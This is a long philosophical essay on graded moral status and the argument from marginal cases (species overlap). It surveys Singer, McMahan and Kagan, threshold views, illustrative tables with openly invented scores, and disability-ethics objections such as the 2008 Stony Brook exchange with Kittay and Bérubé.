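# Graded Moral Status and Humans with Severe Cognitive Disabilities

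## The argument from marginal cases and the idea of graded moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A fingernail has no moral status, so nobody needs a reason to cut one. Most people think that a dog has some, and that someone who hurts a dog for fun wrongs the dog and not just its owner. Adults without cognitive disabilities have what philosophers call full moral status, which includes strong rights against being killed or used. Most people believe that humans with severe cognitive disabilities also have full moral status, and that animals do not.

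It is hard to explain why humans would have higher moral status than animals. The usual answers cite abilities that adult humans have and animals lack, such as reasoning, planning, and knowing themselves as beings with a past and a future. But some humans have probably never had those abilities and never will, and some animals may have them to at least the same degree. If a being's moral status rises with its cognitive capacities, then some people with severe cognitive disabilities have lower moral status than some animals, and perhaps lower than some future AI systems. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether to accept that conclusion and, if not, which of the beliefs behind it to give up.

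### Full moral status

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the core of full moral status as a stringent presumption against interference. Others may not kill the being, experiment on it or directly cause it to suffer, even to save several other beings with the same status. The presumption can give way when, say, a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then there is something left over to regret. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help the being and a strong reason to treat it fairly. (A farmer who feeds his chickens does not have to worry about fair shares.)

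Moral status gives reasons to everyone. A parent who kills his child violates the child's status, as any stranger would, and also violates a duty that only parents have. The reasons are also for the sake of the being itself. Suppose a country protected people with severe cognitive disabilities only because their families would otherwise suffer, or because officials would abuse any power to make exceptions. It would be treating them as if they had full moral status, which is different from their having it. Some replies to the argument from marginal cases, discussed below, justify this treatment without showing that these people have full moral status.

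Full moral status usually also includes equality among those who have it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes the "equal wrongness thesis", which holds that when killing is wrong, it is equally wrong whatever the victim's age, intelligence or temperament. This thesis is hard to reconcile with a graded (or scalar) view, on which moral status comes in degrees that depend on a being's capacities.

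### Whom the debate concerns

The debate concerns fewer people than its vocabulary suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* confines it to what it calls radical cognitive disabilities, which are present from birth or early in life and limit or rule out a capacity that some theory requires for full moral status. The capacity might be consciousness of oneself as a being that lasts through time, practical rationality (governing one's actions by reasoning about what to do), or the ability to make and answer moral demands.

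The four authors stipulate the category of radical cognitive disability without assuming that any particular person, or anyone at all, belongs to it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone does. *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that they took the word "radical" from McMahan but dropped his definition because it included the comparison with animals that they wanted to examine.

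"Severe" and "profound" intellectual disability, by contrast, are clinical classifications of actual people. Someone with such a diagnosis may or may not have a radical cognitive disability, and tests can miss capacities, especially in people who do not speak. People with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, who make up most of those with any intellectual disability, fall outside the debate because few philosophers would deny that they have every capacity the theories require. There is also no parallel debate about people who cannot see or walk, or who have depression.

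People who lose capacities later in life, for example through dementia, raise other questions, such as whether moral status can outlast the capacity that first conferred it and how much say the earlier self has over the later one. Infants also differ, because most of them will learn to reason and plan, so a theorist who bases status on those capacities can try to appeal to their potential. That appeal is much harder to make for a person with a lifelong disability, unless "potential" is defined so broadly that it also covers many animals. This is why lifelong disability, rather than infancy, became the hardest case for theories that base moral status on capacities.

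### The argument

Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* finds versions of this reasoning in Jeremy Bentham and the third-century philosopher Porphyry. Its modern use began with Peter Singer and Tom Regan in the 1970s. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) started from the movements for racial equality of the time. In the later version that opens his book *Animal Liberation*, he points out that humans differ in intelligence, in moral capacity, and even in their capacity for pleasure and pain, so a belief in human equality can't be a belief that humans are in fact alike.

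Regan (1975), in *Do Animals Have a Right to Life?*, examined possible bases for an equal human right to life. He rejected reason, free choice and a concept of oneself because some humans lack them and some animals may have them. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, would include these humans, but it would also include animals. He then considered the idea that human life has a worth of its own, which we recognise without being able to say what it rests on. He replied that groups of humans had claimed to intuit a special worth in themselves before, and that such claims had made prejudice look respectable. The most plausible basis he could find was that every human has interests whose satisfaction makes that human's life go better, but animals have such interests too.

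Put in general form, the argument runs:

1. Someone justifies ranking every human above every animal by pointing to a capacity that animals lack.
2. Some humans also lack that capacity, or have no more of it than some animals.
3. So if the lack justifies a lower status for those animals, it justifies a lower status for those humans.
4. It does not justify a lower status for those humans.
5. So it does not justify a lower status for those animals.

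The argument works for almost any capacity one cares to name. Choose a demanding one, such as the ability to do mathematics, and some humans fall short; choose an easy one, such as the ability to feel pain, and pigs qualify. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* observes, one property escapes, namely being human. But whoever falls back on it has changed the subject. They can no longer say that humans rank higher because humans are more intelligent. They have to say that being human matters in itself, which invites the charge of speciesism, meaning the favouring of individuals because of their species. (Critics use the word for an unjustified bias.)

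The conclusion removes only one justification for treating animals worse. It does not show that animals have a right to life, and Regan needed his separate point about interests to reach that claim.

### Raising one group or lowering the other

The argument can logically run in either direction. Singer and Regan started from the belief that it would be wrong to treat people with cognitive disabilities as farmers and laboratories treat animals, and concluded that the treatment of animals had to improve. Someone more certain that animals lack full moral status could start from that belief instead and conclude that some humans lack it too.

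The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers who base moral status on individual capacities would rather raise the treatment of animals than lower that of disabled people. McMahan is one of them, but he recognizes that neither change can be carried through completely. If killing an infant with anencephaly, who is born without the higher brain, is seriously wrong, and humans and animals with similar capacities must have similar status, then killing an animal with no capacity for consciousness is also seriously wrong. McMahan finds that conclusion unacceptable. Fully lowering the treatment of disabled people would be worse, because it would allow any experiment permitted on animals to be performed on people with radical cognitive disabilities who have comparable capacities.

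### The name

The name comes from Jan Narveson, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo who did not accept the argument. Narveson (1977), in *Animal Rights*, reviewed *Animal Liberation* together with an anthology that Regan and Singer had edited. He proposed to speak of "marginal cases" because the argument applies general moral principles to untypical cases of humanity. (The review came out in Polish as *Czy zwierzętom przysługują prawa?* (1980).)

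Narveson himself treated morality as something like an agreement among self-interested rational beings. Animals have nothing to offer or threaten in such a bargain, so it excludes them. Some humans can't bargain either, but people who can bargain have reasons to protect them: they love their children, they might become disabled themselves, and they respect the feelings of other people's relatives. He concluded that marginal cases were not much of a problem. Jamieson (1981), in *Rational Egoism and Animal Rights*, objected that the theory allows principled indifference to some humans as well as to animals.

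Jamieson's objection looks right. All three of Narveson's reasons protect people with cognitive disabilities for somebody else's sake, so none gives those people moral status in the sense defined above. The appeal to self-interest is especially weak for this group, since nobody old enough to bargain is at risk of being born with a disability.

Few people now defend the word "marginal". Animal Ethics, an animal advocacy organisation, prefers "species overlap", arguing that the people concerned are fully human and that there are many of them. It also complains that a defender of speciesism coined the older name. That is unfair to Narveson, who coined it in a review where he also rejects speciesism, if speciesism means that biological membership of a species carries moral weight by itself.

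Cora Diamond and like-minded philosophers have a deeper objection. They reject taking the typical adult as the model of a being with full moral status and then asking whether that status can extend to infants and people with cognitive disabilities. Renaming the argument would not satisfy them, because the comparison with animals would remain.

### Disabled people as test cases

Very little of this work began as an inquiry into disability, and disabled people served as test cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers who made these claims mostly wanted to change how people treat animals or fetuses, or at least to test the reasons people give for that treatment.

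In the abortion debate, the argument from marginal cases is used to test the claim that a fetus lacks full moral status because it is not self-aware. If that reasoning is right, some humans long past birth also lack full moral status. Anyone who finds that conclusion intolerable needs a different account of the fetus's moral status.

The argument about animals usually focuses on research. Scientists use large numbers of chimpanzees and other primates in painful and often lethal experiments, and there is broad agreement that most such work is acceptable if it could greatly benefit human health and minimizes harm. But researchers may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research unless she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representative consents. Those protections hold even if she understands the study no better than a chimpanzee would.

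The contrast is starker under an American rule that lets regulators approve certain drugs based on animal tests when human trials would be unethical or infeasible. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes*, these tests give better evidence the more the animal resembles us in relevant ways, including cognitive ones. A resemblance that might be a reason to protect the animal is therefore also a reason to experiment on it.

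The main entry describes "philosophical blowback" from these debates. A claim designed to embarrass meat-eaters or opponents of abortion also has consequences for people with severe cognitive disabilities, whom its author may hardly have had in mind.

### Two kinds of grading

"Lower status" can mean two different things. The simpler meaning is that the same interest counts for less when a being with lower status has it. If a woman and a dog feel equally bad pain, and the woman has higher status in this sense, then stopping her pain matters more.

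Narveson considered the view that a human's suffering matters more than a cow's. He thought it would need something like an instrument to measure raw pain and an amplifier to multiply the reading by the sufferer's level of development, from 1.0 for Beethoven down to 0.00001 for a crustacean.

Graded moral status can also mean that beings at different levels have different rights. For instance, every being with some moral status might have a claim not to be caused pain, while only some have a claim not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two meanings as differences in how strong our moral reasons are and differences in which reasons apply, and adds that a theory could use both. It also says that nobody has yet worked out in fine detail what each degree of status would involve.

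One can hold that beings differ in their rights without holding that their comparable interests differ in weight. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, hold that the comparable interests of all sentient beings count equally. They also allow trade-offs between different beings' interests, with exceptions that leave room for some beings to have rights that others lack.

DeGrazia (2008), in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?*, observes that many people already hold views which imply that animals have some moral status but less than persons have, and that some say the same of fetuses. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, explicitly defends a hierarchy in which animals count but have a lower status than people.

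The main alternative to grading moral status is to set a threshold, a minimum level of a capacity at which a status begins. Threshold views normally use what John Rawls called a range property, which everything within a range has equally. His example was the property of being inside a circle, which all the points within it share equally, however near they are to the edge. On this view, a brilliant adult and a less intelligent one have equal status because both meet the threshold.

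Some views combine degrees of moral status with a threshold. On Mary Anne Warren's view, a being's status rises with its relevant properties up to a threshold and no further. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, says that philosophers quite commonly accept a principle of this sort.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a single score measured the capacities that matter to moral status. The scores below are made up, and the pig is given a higher score than the person with a radical cognitive disability only to show what follows from that assumption. Each being faces a harm of 10 units.

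| Being | Invented score | Harm under proportional weighting | Harm under equal consideration | Status with a threshold at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 100 | 10 | 10 | Full |
| Human with a radical cognitive disability | 10 | 1 | 10 | Less than full |
| Pig | 15 | 1.5 | 10 | Less than full |
| AI system | 120 | 12 | 10 | Full |

Proportional weighting multiplies the harm by the score divided by 100. Someone who follows it and can prevent only one harm would spare the AI system rather than the typical adult, and the pig rather than the disabled person. Ten such harms to people with radical cognitive disabilities would carry the same weight as one to a typical adult.

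Under equal consideration, all four harms count the same only because they are stipulated to be equal, and often they won't be. A being with long-term plans may lose more by dying than a being without them. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) describes what David DeGrazia calls the Interests Model, on which all sentient beings have the same moral status, but we owe more to those whose interests are more numerous or stronger. Someone who holds this view can save the adult before the pig without granting the adult higher moral status. They may also have to save the adult before the disabled person, if the disabled person's interest in survival is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that views of this type offer "cold comfort" to defenders of human equality.

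A threshold at 50 gives the typical adult and the AI system equal status, so the extra 20 points stop mattering. It doesn't help the disabled person or the pig, and by itself it provides no way to choose between them. A mixed view like Warren's, in which status rises up to 50 and then stays flat, would give weighted harms of 10 for the typical adult, 2 for the disabled person, 3 for the pig and 10 for the AI system.

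Lowering the threshold for full moral status to 10 would include the disabled person, who scores 10, but any threshold that low would also include the pig, which scores 15.

The figures for the AI system apply only if it can be harmed. If nothing can go well or badly for it, the harm is zero rather than 10 units, and multiplying it by a score of 120 still gives zero.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

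The difficulty about where to draw the line is general, and one can state it without numbers. Most people find each of these claims plausible:

- Capacity: moral status follows a being's own cognitive capacities, so that a being with no more of them than another has no higher status.
- Overlap: some humans have no more of those capacities than some animals.
- Equality: all humans have equal moral status, above that of those animals.

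For a human and an animal of the sort the overlap claim describes, the capacity claim implies that the human's status is no higher than the animal's, but the equality claim implies that it is higher. At least one of the three claims must therefore be false.

A theory with a single sharp threshold runs into the contradiction just as a graded theory does. But a graded theory also has a second problem, which Animal Ethics calls the argument from differences among humans. If more capacity always means more status, then Einstein's interests count for more than his neighbour's, and equality fails even among people without disabilities.

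Some philosophers dispute the overlap claim. They can question the evidence that any humans have as little of the relevant capacities as some animals do, or they can choose a capacity that is more common among humans than practical rationality, such as caring about something or giving and receiving love. The second approach leaves fewer humans whose status is in doubt, but so far it has not covered all of them, and some animals may also be able to care and love.

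A larger set of replies rejects the capacity claim. Most of these are group-based accounts, which derive a being's status from its membership in a species or community, or from its relations to the members. Individual-based accounts, by contrast, derive it only from the being's own attributes, which one could discover by examining that being alone. One could find out this way whether a creature is self-conscious, but not whether it is somebody's daughter or belongs to a species whose members normally reason.

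On a group-based account, the person with a score of 10 can have full moral status while the pig with a score of 15 lacks it, because status depends on group membership. A few individual-based accounts allow the same result by basing status on what a person could have been, or on the genetic basis for a capacity, rather than on the capacity she has.

The remaining claim, the equality claim, is that all humans have equal moral status and rank above animals. Those who make sentience the minimum for full moral status keep all sentient humans equal but no longer rank them above animals. Under Narveson's bargain, the humans in question keep most or all of their protections but not their equal status. The other possibility is to accept that some humans have a lower moral status than others.

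## The case for accepting that some humans have lower status

Most philosophers who accept this last option do so reluctantly. They think they can explain why killing a person is worse than killing a squirrel, and they accept the option because their explanation does not cover every human. McMahan writes in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that when he asked classes of students for their own explanation, they always named mental capacities, such as self-consciousness, planning for the future, telling right from wrong and using language. He can't recall any student answering that we belong to the human species or have immortal souls, though he allows that many might have said so after more thought.

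A classroom poll proves little about ethics, but it suggests that the capacity explanation isn't just an invention of philosophers. The explanation doesn't threaten the full moral status of people with physical disabilities, since a person who cannot walk can have every capacity on the students' list. People with radical cognitive disabilities, however, would need some other basis for full moral status. McMahan (2005) examined several candidates in *Our Fellow Creatures* and concluded that none gives us a moral reason to treat animals worse than humans whose capacities and potential are no higher.

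McMahan (2009) points out in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that, for the reason given earlier, anyone who gives up the capacity explanation can also no longer defend late abortion by appealing to the fetus's lack of self-awareness.

A defender of abortion could turn instead to Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that a fetus has no right to the use of a woman's body, whatever its status. McMahan replies with a case in which a woman could achieve the same aim either by an abortion or by injuring the fetus in a way that would leave the child in intermittent pain for life. The child's life would still be worth living. Thomson's argument would allow the injury whenever it allowed the abortion, which McMahan thinks nobody can reasonably accept. His argument works only for people who already accept late abortion. He admits that others can take it as support for the conservative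 view of the fetus.

The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that comparing human and animal cognition makes sense. McMahan answers that a fetus that has just become conscious has less capacity for reasoning, social life and self-awareness than an adult chimpanzee, and that a few years later the child has more of all three. Development is gradual, and a genetic condition or an injury could stop it at any point, so he infers that some humans probably have capacities in the chimpanzee's range or below.

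### Pain and killing

Peter Singer's version of the case begins with a principle that sounds egalitarian: like interests deserve equal weight. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, gives the example of two starving beings of different species. They need different food, but their interests in not starving count the same. Under this principle, a being's interests don't count for less because it can't talk or reason. A professor, a child with a radical cognitive disability and a pig therefore have equally strong claims to relief from equally painful burns.

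Singer regards killing a self-aware being, one that sees itself as existing over time, as worse than killing a being that is not self-aware, other things being equal and whatever their species. A self-aware being can want to go on living and can have plans that death would defeat. Without self-awareness, a being may lose future pleasures when it dies, but it has no hopes for its future. Some humans lack this self-awareness, and some animals may have it. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer therefore argues that we should drop the belief in the equal value of human life and adopt a graduated view that covers humans and animals alike.

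"Lower status" is a slightly misleading description of Singer's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utilitarian who weighs interests by their number, strength and character has no real need for a concept of moral status. Singer grades the value of lives and the wrongness of ending them, but not the importance of suffering.

Shelly Kagan objects that the equal weighting rests only on intuition. Someone with the opposite intuition could say that it matters whether a human feels the pain. Hopster replies that a racist could likewise say it matters whether a white man feels the pain, and that people have a selfish motive for favouring their own kind. He also worries that human and animal interests are often too dissimilar for "equal weight" to have a clear meaning. That worry is less pressing here, because the pains of a child and a chimpanzee with similar capacities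 are about as comparable as pains in different species can be.

### The tie to one's own future

McMahan agrees that death harms some beings more than others, but he measures the harm differently, by the victim's "time-relative interest". This is the value of the victim's future, discounted for weak psychological ties between the victim now and the victim later. He thinks the discount matters for a fetus, because it has almost no psychological connection with the adult it would become. He therefore rejects measuring the harm only by the good life the victim would otherwise have had, which would imply that a fetus loses more than anyone because it has a whole lifetime ahead of it.

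McMahan gives no figures for this. The figures below are invented only to show how the discount works, and they represent the tie as a single number between 0 and 1.

| Being | Years ahead | Good per year | Tie to own future | Interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Late-term fetus | 80 | 10 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Adult with a radical cognitive disability | 40 | 5 | 0.3 | 60 |

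The disabled adult's figure falls because the tie is weaker and because, according to McMahan, people with radical cognitive disabilities cannot attain certain goods, such as difficult achievements and friendships based on deep mutual understanding.

The same discount has a consequence that McMahan calls highly counterintuitive. Suppose a treatment could give a fetus with such a disability typical capacities. The fetus would have only a weak interest in the treatment, because the resulting adult would have little psychological connection with it. For the same reason, there is little objection, for the individual's own sake, to causing a typical fetus to develop such a disability. McMahan responds by adding an impersonal reason, which is that it is better for a better life to be lived, whoever lives it. But he can't explain why we would not have the same reason to enhance animals, and he leaves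 the problem open. We should be less confident in what the theory implies about killing if it needs this much repair in a case so close to its subject.

McMahan adds a separate requirement of respect for persons, because if only interests mattered, killing a person with few years left would be much less wrong than killing one with many. Everyone who is self-conscious, or can care about things or act on reasons, is above a threshold and has the same strong, though not absolute, protection against being sacrificed for others. Below the threshold, protection is weaker and can vary.

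So McMahan does not make status proportional to capacity at every level, and he says he knows of nobody who does. But he has to explain why crossing one line should matter so much. He suggests that the capacities of persons differ in kind from those of animals, even though they evolved gradually. This is in tension with his reply to Kittay, which relies on the absence of any sudden leap in a child's development. At some stage a child must be barely below the line, and it is hard to see how the next small step could so greatly change how others may treat her.

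### Whether the disability is a misfortune

McMahan (1996) argues in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* that people with radical cognitive disabilities need not be badly off in the sense that matters to justice. His argument challenges the idea that they have a special claim on society's resources because they are so badly off, a view someone could hold while accepting the claims above about killing.

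He first distinguishes a being's level of well-being from its fortune, his term for how well its life is going by the appropriate standard. A contented dog has a fairly low level of well-being but is not unfortunate, whereas a typical adult with the same level would be.

McMahan argues that we should judge how fortunate a being is by comparing its well-being with what its own highest capacities would have allowed, counting both the capacities it has had and those it was born with the potential to develop. Most people would instead take the standard from the being's species. McMahan tests that standard by imagining three people with the mental life of a contented dog. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and a man of very modest intelligence are in this condition because of strokes, and the third person has had this level of capacity since birth. All three belong to the same species and have the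 same level of well-being, so a species standard would judge them equally unfortunate. Yet most people think Russell's condition is the worst misfortune and the third person's the least.

A person with a congenital radical cognitive disability may never have had the potential for more. If her life is good relative to what is possible for her, then by this standard she is not unfortunate, and principles that give priority to the badly off give her no special claim. (Neglect would still be a misfortune for her, since it would keep her below the well-being she could have.)

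On some principles of justice, a person is entitled to compensation simply because she has less than others, and a human with a severe cognitive disability certainly has less. McMahan replies that dogs have less too, and nobody thinks that justice entitles them to compensation. On the theories he finds most plausible, justice covers only beings with certain psychological capacities, such as rationality and autonomy. If animals are excluded because they lack those capacities, so are some humans. We would still owe these humans beneficence, as we do animals, but justice could not require us to give them the missing capacities, because a being must already have those capacities to come within the scope of justice.

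McMahan acknowledges the weak points in his view. He considers two infants who will never develop further. One had typical potential and lost it through brain damage, and the other never had it. By McMahan's standard, only the first is unfortunate. He suspects that we pity them equally because we forget their histories, and says it would seem more important to repair the first infant's brain than to enhance the second's. Many people will not share that reaction and would simply want to help whichever infant they could.

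McMahan's other, more serious difficulty concerns what counts as potential. If a drug supplies a chemical that someone's brain lacks, we say it awakens a potential that was already there. McMahan can't find a principled difference between that and grafting in new brain tissue. If grafts count too, then people with radical cognitive disabilities would count as unfortunate once surgeons could perform them, and so would dogs if the surgery worked on them. Grau adds in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan already lets comparisons with others affect whether someone is deprived, and so has no good reason to exclude comparisons with the rest of the species.

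In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan suggests a principle that brings people with severe cognitive disabilities back within the scope of equality. Under this principle, they should fare as well, relative to what is possible for them, as other people do relative to what is possible for *them*. The principle also applies to animals, but he thinks it would mainly require leaving them alone. This position is much less harsh than the 1996 conclusion.

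### Convergence

We could treat humans and animals with similar capacities consistently by raising the standard for the animals or lowering it for the humans, and McMahan thought the only reasonable option was to do some of each. We would have to set the common standard separately for each kind of treatment. For pain, we could keep the present standard for humans and greatly raise the one for animals. For killing, we might have to raise the standard for animals and lower it for humans.

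McMahan gives the example of organ transplants. Most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human, but nobody proposes killing a human with lower capacities than the chimpanzee, even to save several people. Most of the practical changes McMahan wants concern the treatment of animals. He notes that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without. He argues that campaigners for the rights of people with radical cognitive disabilities ought therefore to become vegetarians.

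That much of convergence is easy to welcome, but convergence also requires a rule about when we may kill one individual to benefit others, even if it mostly involves raising the status of animals. Either we may never kill a chimpanzee for its organs, even to save many people, or we may if it would save enough people. If we may, then saving that many people would also justify killing a human with similar capacities, as far as intrinsic properties go, although it might fall well short of justifying killing anyone else.

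### A few broad levels

Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, rejects the principle that similar interests count equally. He argues in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that a harm to a person can matter more than an equally severe harm to a dog. His main argument, as presented in his overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that a being with more of them counts for more unless something special prevents it.

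Taken alone, these two steps would give ordinary adults slightly different statuses, since their capacities differ. This doesn't bother Kagan much, because the differences are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For readers it does bother, he offers what he calls practical realism, the idea that we should evaluate moral rules by how well they would work for people with our actual knowledge and motivation. Since nobody could reliably sort beings into a hundred grades, Kagan expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels, perhaps with persons at the top, then great apes and dolphins, then dogs and pigs, and so on down to insects. In a review, Elmore describes the result as a step function, in which all beings within a category have the same status.

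Kagan would normally assign a being to a level by its species, because we are bad at judging individual animals, but he allows exceptions for individuals who plainly differ from the rest of their species. A golden retriever that somehow acquired a person's mind would move up to our level. Humans with very severe cognitive disabilities could move down, though he does not commit to how far. They might be placed with the apes, with an allowance for the fact that they could have been persons. They might be placed at different levels according to the severity of their disability. Or, because we are bad at telling who falls just short of being a person, the best rules might leave nearly all of them at the top level and lower only the clearest cases. He adds that if people can't bring themselves to treat these humans like animals with similar minds, the rules should take that into account.

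Practical realism makes Kagan's view much gentler than his two-step argument suggests, but it makes a disabled person's equality depend on other people's limitations. If better tests let us identify who falls short, we would have less reason to keep those people at the highest status. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) poses a related dilemma for anyone who ranks humans above animals such as dogs and cows. Either some humans with severe cognitive disabilities have significantly lower status, or status rests on properties so remote from anyone's actual capacities that it is hard to see why they matter.

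In a review of *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Selter notes that an animal may suffer more than a person from a painful treatment because it can't understand that the treatment will help. A system that gives less weight to beings with less developed minds could then disadvantage them when they suffer most. The same would apply to a child with a radical cognitive disability who is frightened by an injection. In a review essay, van der Deijl also rejects two of the central premises of Kagan's argument that how bad a pain is depends on who feels it.

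### One rescue

Suppose a building is on fire and a rescuer can save either a six-year-old child with a radical cognitive disability or a six-year-old chimpanzee. The child and the chimpanzee have similar capacities and are equally frightened.

For Singer, the child's fear and the chimpanzee's count equally, and if neither sees itself as existing over time, neither has plans that death would thwart. He thinks the rescuer should consider how much good each would have in the years ahead and who else would suffer from the loss. The child may well live longer, and she probably has parents who love her. Both are strong reasons to save her, but the first reason would favour the chimpanzee if the child's condition shortened her life.

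McMahan would make a similar comparison, with a discount for how weakly each is connected to its own future. Neither reaches his threshold for respect. But he holds that parents have special reasons to protect their child and that everyone else must respect the parents' commitment. Even a visiting Martian would have this reason to save the girl. He thinks belonging to the same species might justify some further partiality, though probably not much.

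Kagan has no single verdict because he has not settled which level the child belongs to. Two of his three placements allow her to rank above the chimpanzee, and the third could produce a tie. David DeGrazia's work suggests a tie on status on either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his 2008 article among proposals to make status proportional to morally relevant attributes, and the child and the chimpanzee have similar attributes. His later book with Joseph Millum gives comparable interests equal weight, so the rescuer again has to compare what each stands to lose.

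So in the ordinary case there is usually a good reason to save the child. Now suppose that she has no living relatives and that the chimpanzee has somewhat greater capacities and as many years ahead. Singer's view then favours the chimpanzee, and so does McMahan's unless shared species outweighs the chimpanzee's advantages. On a proportional view the chimpanzee also has higher status. Kagan might still favour the child. Most people will find the first three answers appalling, and a defender of the capacity view has to say that these people are wrong.

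Rescue is also an easier test for a theory than killing. Most of us think we may save our own child before a stranger's, but not that we may kill the stranger for his organs. A theory can therefore let us save the disabled child first without giving her a strong right against being killed.

### Status without degrees

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, John Rossi and David Wendler, deny that moral status has degrees. On the simplest version of this view, a being either matters for its own sake or doesn't, and beings differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. Others doubt that we need the concept at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Benjamin Sachs, who thinks that talk of status merely obscures the question of which attributes ground which rights. Anita Silvers objects that theories of moral status exclude people without good reason, and would rather start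 with a scheme of justice that includes as many beings as possible.

Abolishing degrees of moral status protects people with radical cognitive disabilities from having their pain discounted, which is an advantage over Kagan's view, but it protects their lives much less. Suppose both adults in the table above need a hospital's only ventilator. Every unit of interest counts the same, whoever has it. On the table's invented figures, the typical adult's interest in living is 320 and the disabled adult's is 60, so the typical adult gets the ventilator, as he would in every choice between two patients with these figures. If we may add interests together, saving him would even come before saving five people with radical cognitive disabilities, whose interests sum to 300.

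Everyone in this calculation has equal status. The unequal treatment comes entirely from the claim that some people lose less by dying. Anyone who rejects that treatment has to dispute the claim or deny that the size of the loss should determine who is rescued. One could also give every being with moral status the same right not to be killed, however weak its interest in living. That would protect people with radical cognitive disabilities from being killed for their organs, but pigs would have the right as well.

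### Infants born without the higher brain

Anencephaly is the hardest test for convergence. An infant with this condition has no capacity for consciousness and so, as McMahan says, can no more be badly off than a plant can. The infant therefore has no interests to weigh under Singer's principle. If moral status requires sentience, the infant has none on a view without degrees.

Many people nevertheless think it would be seriously wrong to kill the infant. As described earlier, McMahan can't accept what that would imply about animals that could never be conscious, so here convergence requires lowering the infant's status rather than raising the animals'. The remaining reasons to protect the infant would come from other people, above all the parents.

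One could accept this result and still protect the child in the fire, since she, unlike the infant, can suffer and enjoy her life. But accepting it means dismissing a strong conviction that the infant, a human being, should be protected, because none of the infant's capacities supports it. Someone who keeps the conviction needs a reason to protect the infant that doesn't depend on the infant's capacities, and that reason might give the child full moral status too.

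## The objections from disability ethics

The child in the fire and the adult who needs the ventilator are invented, so a philosopher decides what they can and can't do, and nobody who knows them is there to disagree. In September 2008, the philosophy department of Stony Brook University in New York held a conference that included such disagreement. Singer and McMahan spoke, as did Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has epilepsy and very significant cognitive disabilities, can't speak, and walks with great difficulty. Michael Bérubé, a literature professor, brought his son Jamie, a teenager with Down syndrome.

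Some critics from disability ethics say that philosophers have their facts wrong, which puts the overlap claim in doubt. Others reject the capacity claim, or think it is wrong to compare disabled people with animals even where the comparison is accurate. One can accept any of these criticisms without accepting the others.

### The exchange at Stony Brook

Bérubé (2008) reports in *More untimely stuff about disability* that McMahan pointed out that nobody had yet given a cogent argument for the equal moral status of people with severe and profound cognitive impairments. McMahan expected everyone to agree that killing someone in the room would be worse than killing a squirrel. He wanted to know why, and said he had heard no convincing answer from those who rejected his own.

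Singer suggested that a rational alien attending the conference disguised as a human would have more in common with him than a person with severe cognitive disabilities would. (Bérubé, watching on a video feed next to Jamie, started giggling. At the group photograph he announced that he was such an alien and asked why Singer felt any solidarity with him.)

Koshak and Reynolds (2024), in *Ability*, reproduce Kittay's own transcript of part of the final session. Singer asked her to name the morally significant psychological capacities in which people with the most profound disabilities are superior to pigs or dogs. She shook her head. Singer told her this was a factual question and she had to "put up or stop saying that". Kittay replied that she had to get over a feeling of nausea before she could answer.

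Kittay's case for the equality of her daughter, Sesha, rests on relationships and doesn't depend on Sesha surpassing a pig in any capacity. Kittay named no such capacity, but she would need to only if she had claimed that one exists. Singer's wording suggests he thought she had. The philosopher Alice Crary, who returned to the exchange a decade later, thinks Singer was wrong to demand a list of capacities, and Kittay agrees with her.

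Neither side changed its position much. Bérubé told McMahan afterwards that he agreed about the squirrel, but that their agreement was historically contingent. A few hundred years earlier, he said, the two of them would have found it just as obvious that killing a slave mattered less than killing a free man. McMahan answered that philosophy is all about repeatedly questioning such distinctions, but he did not withdraw the premise. Singer, to his credit, attended every session on Friday and Saturday in what Bérubé calls a largely hostile environment.

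### Describing people one does not know

On the opening night Bérubé had complained about a passage in *Rethinking Life and Death* (1994) where Singer wrote that parents cannot expect a child with Down syndrome to play the guitar, appreciate science fiction or learn a foreign language. By 2008 Bérubé's son Jamie was a Star Wars enthusiast who could ask for goat's cheese in French. For five years he and his father had been discussing the film *Babe*, which had introduced him to the question of whether it is right to eat animals. Bérubé admits that he once made a similar mistake when he wrote that Jamie would not be able to tell early Beatles songs from late ones.

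This is embarrassing for Singer, but it does limited damage to the graded view. Most people with Down syndrome have mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, so the debate is not about them. To undermine the overlap claim, a critic has to raise similar doubts about people who show much less ability.

Koshak and Reynolds complain that philosophers who use the argument from marginal cases rely on a common picture of profound disability instead of evidence. Lawrence Becker thought it undeniable that some people with profound disabilities lack self-consciousness, memory and imagination as much as some animals do. Daniel Dombrowski opened his history of the argument with Becker's summary and never asked whether anyone fits the description. Koshak and Reynolds say that such writers conflate profound disability with a complete lack of ability, by choosing an ability that is supposed to matter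 and then assuming that people with profound disabilities don't have it.

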